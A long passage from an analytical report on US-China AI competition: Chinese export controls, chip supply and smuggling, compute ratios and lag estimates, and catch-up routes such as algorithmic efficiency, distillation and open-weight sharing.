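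Beijing has conflicting goals for AI prices. In the Five-Year Plan, it promises to tackle "vicious competition" across industry by monitoring capacity and policing prices. But nearly free models help AI Plus reach its adoption targets more than anything else does, so ending the price wars would make those targets harder to reach.

### Closing the exits

Beijing has been far more decisive about what leaves the country. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, relying largely on other companies' models. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in May 2025, after which the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. The move also got it around American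 restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

The NDRC ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By June 2026 Meta had cut its operational and data links with the company, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By September the founders were back in control, but it was still unclear who would own the company. Tencent might become the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

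Beijing got its way even though the company had left China, the buyer was American and the sale had closed. Chinese founders who hoped to escape the party-state by moving to Singapore will have seen that the move may not protect them. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that officials also began investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export rules. On 1 July new regulations gave the government broad powers to unwind completed deals involving sensitive technology.

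That month regulators discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Tan reports that the talks covered proprietary and open-weight models, and tighter scrutiny of who may invest in AI start-ups. The commerce ministry led the consultations, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes a proposal to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance.

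The United States had acted first, in June, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It later eased the restrictions on Fable. Chinese officials were reportedly worried that others could use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software. Each government now has reason to cite the other's restrictions when it tightens its own.

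On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that adds 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Party-run Global Times, describes two levels of control. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would restrict exports of other technologies, including designs for AI chips built in stacked layers.

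The controls would have generous exceptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing but would still need a licence. If the final list applies to new open-weight releases, laboratories that used to publish models freely would need the ministry's consent, and officials could hold back the best models without owning any of the companies that make them.

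### Whether Beijing could merge its laboratories

Beijing has the legal means to attempt the kind of nationalisation that *AI 2027* imagines. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property. The state can also refuse licences, redirect chips or block a company's access to capital. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company linked to Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Chinese courts are unlikely to stop the Party from doing something similar to an AI laboratory.

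Fully merging China's AI companies would be much harder than halting a listing. Beijing merged the country's two big train makers in 2015, but it owned both. Alibaba has shareholders around the world, ByteDance has American investors, and Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Officials would have to buy out or dispossess these owners, then get rival teams that are used to different chips and software to work together.

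The main attraction of combining laboratories would be compute. If five equally large Chinese laboratories pooled all their chips, the American lead, which Lin Junyang estimated at ten to a hundred times, would shrink to between two and twenty times. That would be an enormous gain if the lead is tenfold, but not nearly enough if it is a hundredfold. Even this is optimistic, because companies need many of their chips to serve customers and cannot easily combine different makes in a single training run.

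If Beijing combined its AI companies into a single project, it would lose most of the benefits competition has brought. DeepSeek became a leading laboratory although no one had chosen it as a national champion, and a planner building a single project in 2023 would probably have picked a larger company. A single project would also commit to one set of methods, so a wrong choice would hold back the whole country. Some researchers would leave for other work, and private investors would avoid any industry they thought Beijing might take over next. Foreign customers would have more reason to distrust the project's products.

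The losses from merging laboratories would be smaller later. Several laboratories are more useful than one large one while nobody knows which method leads to superintelligence, but pooling their resources looks much better once someone has shown that a method works and only needs to be scaled up. Beijing is therefore most likely to decide on a merger after an American breakthrough, when it would have little time to carry it out.

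The Five-Year Plan does not propose merging the private laboratories, but it encourages leading companies to form research consortia. The government could also give one or two of them priority for chips while the others carried on. These measures would provide much of the benefit of a merger without the fight over ownership.

### Control and invention

Many Western observers long thought that a state like China's could not innovate. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma" in which rulers hold back growth and invention if they keep tight control but may lose power if they loosen it. Autocrats also spend money on their supporters that could fund research, and they suppress the free exchange of ideas that discovery depends on.

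Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) argues that the Party kept firm political control while it invested in education, tolerated a large private sector, welcomed foreign investors and let scientists travel and join international research networks. The Party came to rely less on banning information outright and more on making unwelcome material slow to find or burying it under other content. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, ahead of France, Germany and Japan.

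The old claim that China cannot innovate is wrong in its simple form, since China produced DeepSeek and leads the world in electric cars. But given the AI Index figures, Chatham House overstates the case when it says China rivals the United States in venture capital for AI. Chatham House also attributes China's success partly to foreign money and the free movement of scientists and ideas. If that is right, Beijing's tightening in 2026 puts some of that success at risk, because it blocks foreign takeovers, subjects start-ups that move abroad to investigation and requires licences for technology exports.

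A narrower version of the old claim is harder to dismiss. An authoritarian state may catch up quickly but have trouble leading, because a leader has nobody to copy and must let people pursue ideas that officials find useless or dangerous. Yao Shunyu's remark that Chinese teams excel once someone has shown that an approach works is consistent with this, but also with a much simpler explanation, that Chinese laboratories have too few chips to test unproven ideas at scale. Until those laboratories have about as much compute as their American competitors, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to politics.

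## How far chip supply limits Chinese AI

Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than American ones, partly because China can't yet make enough good chips and partly because the US government limits what it can buy. This shortage is the biggest obstacle to a Chinese lead. Estimates from late 2026 suggest that the United States will stay ahead until at least 2030, with 3 to 17 times as much computing power as China, depending on what the US government lets China buy and how many good chips Chinese factories can make.

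Chinese companies get their computing power by buying Chinese chips, or by buying American chips under licence, smuggling them, or renting them in data centres abroad.

### From chipmaking tools to data centres

Chip manufacturers use lithography machines to print patterns on silicon wafers with light. Finer patterns fit more transistors into each square millimetre, so the chip can do more arithmetic. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet machines, which China cannot buy. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. According to the research group Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits about twice as many.

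The logic die, a printed piece of silicon, does the calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. A packaging company mounts both on a base with fine wiring. Data-centre builders then connect thousands of finished chips, and software divides the work among them. If the memory or the network is too slow, even a fast logic die sits idle.

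The United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools since October 2022, and of HBM since the end of 2024. It also limits what foreign manufacturers may make for Chinese chip designers. Enforcement has been patchy. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, got about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through a shell company.

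*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that US semiconductor export controls are more about AI than about semiconductors. They are meant to widen the gap in computing power between the United States and China, while American industrial policy adds capacity at home. By this standard, the controls can succeed even if Chinese chips improve every year, as long as American computing power grows faster.

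### Huawei's shortage of memory

Epoch AI compares chipmakers' output in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip first shipped in 2022) that could do the same arithmetic. It estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's are much more powerful, so Huawei's estimated output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar figure for 2026 despite deliberately assuming very high Chinese production, and it expected Huawei's output to fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027.

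Huawei is not short of logic dies. The research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced-chip capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC gave all of that capacity to Huawei, it could supply tens of millions of Ascend dies a year.

The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that of the 1.5 million Ascend chips, 750,000 use slower, more ordinary memory, 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000, or 16 per cent, use HBM made in China. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026.

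Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but improvements in Nvidia's chips will offset much of the benefit to Huawei. Epoch AI calculates how far Huawei would trail Nvidia if it used only Chinese HBM by multiplying two ratios: how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and how much more computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of it. In 2026 the ratios are 73 and 2.7, so Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects the ratios to be 11 and 9 in 2028, which would narrow the gap to about 100 times.

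Epoch AI estimates that, even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. These forecasts rely on company roadmaps and uncertain production figures, but Nvidia would still lead if they were off by a factor of two or three. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Google and Amazon add to the American total with their own chips.

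Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It planned to start shipping systems of up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. In such a large system, distant chips communicate through shared and sometimes congested links, so the software must keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Software is Huawei's weak point. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

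Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one logic die on top of another, which would fit in more transistors without better lithography. Most of the bonding tools for a two-layer stack fall outside American controls. But manufacturing defects ruin a much larger share of large dies than of small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, but only 12 per cent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work with the same density of defects. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 per cent of the large ones. Huawei is therefore practising on phone chips and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia will probably ship stacked chips, made with a much finer process, in 2028.

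### Licensed chips that Beijing keeps out

In January 2026 the United States began considering applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip from the Hopper series, two generations behind the company's newest. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

Beijing then became the main obstacle. In July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after China issued its own import licences case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could probably buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but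 had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter, which would be only $4,000 for each chip in Hong Kong. An H200 costs far more than that, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

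If the number is right, Beijing is giving up a lot of computing power. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so the chips in Hong Kong would equal two-thirds of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed affair

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly a million H100-equivalents, or more if many of the chips are newer. Smuggling on this scale would have given China more computing power than Huawei will make in 2026.

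Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers that anyone may sell. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what AI servers cost. The researchers value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. They sell data on the chip industry and say their private sources show more, but outsiders can't check those sources.

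Court cases support the general picture. Anthropic cites one in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law did not clearly cover such rentals. Megaspeed is also suspected of sending chips on to China, which would be illegal. Singapore investigated whether someone had made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia and possibly onwards, and Malaysia also opened an investigation, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Neither government has announced any finding of wrongdoing by Megaspeed.

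The affair became a political crisis in November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from that December, cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused its inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department's export control office. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom leaks described as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Elon Musk and David Sacks, who advise Trump on technology, questioned the spying allegation. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

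Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day, saying that information from the US government had left it confident he was no security risk (Stanciuc, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, 2026). After 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had reached China but said the company had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). He then denied that Megaspeed had diverted chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Has Not Sold Restricted Chips to China*, 2026). If Nvidia really did not know, that would be a defence for the company but hardly for the controls, because even the manufacturer could not tell where its chips went.

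### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, American law restricted the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a company in Beijing could train a model on hardware in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. This was much easier than smuggling chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent.

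The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security acted against this practice in mid-November with a rule written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

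Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

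Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

Companies reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. But the rule requires licences rather than imposing a ban, so its long-term effect depends on how many Commerce grants. Chinese companies may also still build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

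Nobody knows China's total computing power because so much of the chip supply is hidden. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates. One adds up the chip supply, and the other works backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both come to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about six weeks of Nvidia's production at its 2026 rate. Their agreement lends the figure some support, but the researchers are confident only that it is correct to within a factor of ten.

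### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group, which studies the Chinese economy, estimated in December 2026 how American policy might change the balance of compute between the United States and China. The estimate compares all the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In its looser scenario, Trump treats chips as something to bargain over, and Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud providers. The American lead peaks at sevenfold in 2027. By 2030 it falls to fivefold if China struggles to expand its own chip production, or threefold if China succeeds.

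In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the limits on remote access, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The American lead rises from 6 to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast.

The doubling is plausible. If rented capacity adds 60 per cent to China's compute, losing it would alone raise a 6-fold American lead to nearly 10-fold. Rhodium's fast-growth case is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in 2030 even with plenty of memory. On that evidence, the strict scenario would probably end closer to 17 than to 5.

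Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has never managed to do. Rhodium itself thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely, because rivalries in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will keep the United States from committing to either course.

### What a lead in compute means in time

A simple formula converts these ratios into a lag in years. If the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor g each year, and one country has R times as much as the other, the country behind reaches the leader's present level after T years, where g^T = R, so T = ln R / ln g.

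The growth in Nvidia's output can stand in for g. Epoch AI expects that output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, a factor of about 2.1 a year. With Rhodium's starting ratio of 6, the lag is ln 6 / ln 2.1 = 1.79 / 0.74, or about 2.4 years. This assumes that compute grows equally fast in both countries, and that their labs devote the same share of it to their largest training run and use it equally well. Training runs can also grow faster than the chip supply if companies put a larger share of their chips into a single run, so the table includes a growth factor of 4 for comparison.

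| Rhodium Group's scenario | US lead in compute | Lag if g = 2.1 | Lag if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, 2027 | 7 times | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| Looser controls, 2030, slow Chinese production | 5 times | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Looser controls, 2030, fast Chinese production | 3 times | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| Strict enforcement, 2027 | 12 times | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, slow Chinese production | 17 times | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |
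| Strict enforcement, 2030, fast Chinese production | 5 times | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". A six-month lag would correspond to a compute ratio of only 2.1^0.5, or about 1.4, so Chinese laboratories were performing as if they had about four times as much compute as Rhodium's ratio implies. Efficient methods and distillation probably account for much of the difference. Timing may also matter, because companies trained the models of early 2026 on chips from previous years, before the latest American build-out. Lin Junyang's much higher estimate of the American lead in compute would imply a lag of three to six years, which is even further from the observed gap.

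The formula therefore estimates China's lag poorly, but it is more useful for estimating the effects of a policy change. Doubling the American lead adds ln 2 / ln g years regardless of the starting point, which is about 11 months if g is 2.1 and six months if it is 4. If Chinese laboratories kept making up the same fourfold shortfall, strict enforcement would lengthen a six-month lag to between 12 and 17 months. That is at the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes tighter controls would secure.

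### Whether controls slow China or speed its self-reliance

Nvidia's Huang argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he defends licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence in China. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues more broadly that the controls gained time but also pushed Chinese companies to build a parallel industry independent of the West.

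Epoch AI thinks export controls have held Huawei back, but it also explains how they could help the company. Laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips run their models on Huawei's Ascend chips and find faults. Huawei fixes the faults, its chips become more attractive, and more laboratories use them. Nvidia improved its own software in much the same way, by working with demanding customers.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, replies that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so selling American chips to China would take few sales from Huawei and would give China more computing power. It calculated that exports of the B30A, a newer Nvidia chip, would cut the American advantage to less than fourfold, and that China could pull slightly ahead if every American chip company sold comparable products there. Anthropic adds that Beijing was spending heavily on a domestic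 chip industry years before the controls began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

Nvidia, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Institute for Progress has the better argument for now. A ban on finished chips increases demand for Huawei's products, while controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit how many it can supply. As long as Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, extra customers may improve its software but will do little to increase its output. That could change towards 2030, when Chinese memory will be less scarce and a guaranteed market could pay for new factories.

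Beijing's refusal to import the H200 also counts against Huang's argument, because the United States can't keep China dependent on American chips that China won't accept. The refusal also means that the H200 licences help China less than their critics fear, at least until Beijing changes its mind.

If Huang is right, Chinese chip production would succeed because of strict enforcement and would otherwise grow slowly. On Rhodium's figures, strict enforcement would then raise the American lead in 2027 from 7 times to 12, but by 2030 the lead would be 5 times under either policy, and China would have its own chip industry. The choice then depends on when AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI. If that happens before about 2029, the temporary lead could decide who reaches superintelligence first. If it takes until well into the 2030s, the United States would have given up its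 hold over China's chip supply for an advantage that had already shrunk.

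## Ways to reach the frontier with less computing power

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than China's chip supply would suggest. In early December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the American frontier. Chinese developers could close the gap by getting more out of their chips or by taking what American companies have learned. They could also catch up if a political decision or a war held the Americans back. Most of these routes would at best bring China level with the United States.

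### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337 points on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

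In cybersecurity the gap looks twice as wide, according to Barry's October estimate for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, with 160 points, compared with 171 for the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place GLM-5.3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, but warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

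The measures differ partly because Chinese models are better at some things than others. In July *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had apparently cut the American lead "from months to weeks". Two days later *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, the new Moonshot model, had scored 32.2 per cent on cyber tests in a British and American government assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Results also vary between cyber tests. In October a DeepSeek model came second in the world on Artificial Analysis's cyber index, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (Park, 2026).

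The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Similarly, when Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

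The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. An average over many releases is steadier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index; its earlier estimate was three.

All these figures leave out models that companies have not released, so they probably understate the American lead. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, and Axios reported in November that both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies also keep some of their best models closed, but they have far fewer chips for training unreleased models.

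### More efficient algorithms

A developer short of chips can try to get more out of each one. Researchers describe the trade-off with a simple product:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and the developer can train as much as if it had twice the chips.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Suppose an American developer has 7 units of compute and a Chinese developer has 1. Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so if both have an efficiency of 1, the American developer has seven times as much. The Chinese developer catches up if it finds methods that are seven times as efficient, since 1 × 7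 = 7 × 1. But if the American developer learns the same methods, it has 7 × 7 = 49 units against 7, and the sevenfold gap returns. To stay level, the Chinese developer needs a sevenfold efficiency advantage that its rivals can't copy, and to lead, it needs a larger one.

If methods everywhere become three times as efficient each year, a sevenfold edge in efficiency is worth ln 7 / ln 3, or about 1.8 years of progress. An edge that large would be hard to keep secret, because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and merely knowing that something is possible helps a rival find it. Yao Shunyu has said that Chinese teams quickly copy an approach once someone has shown that it works, and the same applies to American teams.

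Staying a few months behind the frontier means making up for a smaller shortage of compute than catching up would, but still a large one, since Chinese laboratories already perform as if they had about four times as much compute as Rhodium Group's figures imply. Good engineering explains part of this. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, weakened Nvidia chips made to comply with American export rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after the 2022 export controls. The topics that grew include compressing models, running them on small devices, and fine-tuning that adjusts only a few of a model's parameters. These methods mostly reduce the compute needed to adapt and run a model, not to train a new one from scratch, but they still help at the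 frontier because a company that serves its customers with fewer chips has more left for training.

Algorithmic improvement is, as Anthropic says, "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", but a developer with fewer chips could still win if its methods multiplied its compute by enough. Anthropic's stronger argument is that laboratories find new methods by running experiments, which use compute. A company with seven times the chips can therefore test about seven times as many ideas. The Chinese developer would have to find more valuable methods in far fewer attempts, and then keep them secret. That could happen once, through luck or brilliance, but it is unlikely to sustain a lasting lead.

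### Distillation and the accusations of September 2026

Distilling a rival's finished model is a cheaper way to gain efficiency. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The Chinese developer pays only for the answers, because the American company has already paid for the trial and error that taught its model to solve the problems.

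On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They reached the American models through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that hide where a request comes from, and through premium subscriptions that whole teams shared. When an American company blocked one path, their software switched to another. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

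One of the agencies' lists conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, too late to help train the version of R1 that first alarmed Washington when DeepSeek released it in January. The agencies may have had later updates of DeepSeek's models in mind.

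The charge against Moonshot fits the dates better. The agencies say it took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Raschka, Fable 5 was available by about 9 June, and Moonshot was promoting K3 at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. Five weeks is long enough to collect answers and use them in the last stage of training, but much too short to build a whole model around them.

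Other evidence confirms that distillation is common. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. Anthropic, which is both a target of distillation and a competitor of the accused, cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend. Because this admission comes from a Chinese source, it is stronger evidence than another American accusation would be.

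It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A November report, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), attributes "much" of it to capabilities extracted from American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The amount of data supports the second view. Billions of tokens are a tiny part of the trillions used to train a frontier model, so Chinese companies must still build strong base models themselves. But a small amount of very good data, such as American models supply, can matter a great deal at the end of training.

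Distillation alone can't put a follower ahead, because the stronger model has to exist first. The follower learns how that model answers the questions the follower thought to ask, but not how the Americans will build the next one. The follower can still improve on the original in some ways. If a model solves a hard problem once in ten attempts, a developer can train only on the correct solutions and get a model that succeeds more often. The developer can also combine the best abilities of several American models. But American companies can filter their own models' answers in the same way, without proxies or the risk of losing access.

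They can also make copying harder. The three agencies advise them to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. A company can also keep its best model for internal use, where no proxy can reach it. Anthropic argues that developers need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively, so tighter chip controls would also weaken this route.

Using data from the independent evaluator METR, Mozilla estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the length of task an open-weight model can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The gap is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings, and it shrinks by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 doublings, each month. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But if distillation explains much of the faster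 growth, the trend should flatten before open models catch up, because a follower that depends on copying can improve faster than the leader only while there is still something left to copy.

### Progress shared through open weights

Chinese laboratories also learn from one another. When DeepSeek publishes a model and explains how it works, Moonshot and Zhipu don't have to repeat the experiments behind it. Outside developers improve the published models too. Jin and colleagues found that in every size class, the best fine-tuned versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases.

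That advantage was largest for small models and narrowed as models grew. Frontier models are the largest, so outside developers contribute least where China most needs help. The researchers also found that around major American policy announcements, Chinese developers increased their "forking" of language-model projects (copying them to modify them) by 0.143 forks per project per week, while Americans increased theirs by 0.012. The Chinese increase was about 12 times as large, but it amounts to one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and copying a project is a sign of interest more than of progress.

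A bigger problem is that China's open releases also help the American companies in the lead, which can download the models too. An American company can take an idea from a Chinese release and apply it with seven times the compute, while publishing little about its own methods.

Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that closed models keep open ones in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models continually make new and more valuable tasks possible. Its article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that a closed company can train on live feedback from its users and pay for the next round of investment out of revenue. A developer that gives its model away sees much less of how people use it and earns much less from them. Sharing can keep several Chinese laboratories close behind the frontier at low cost, but one that wanted to get ahead would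 probably have to stop sharing.

### Stealing the weights

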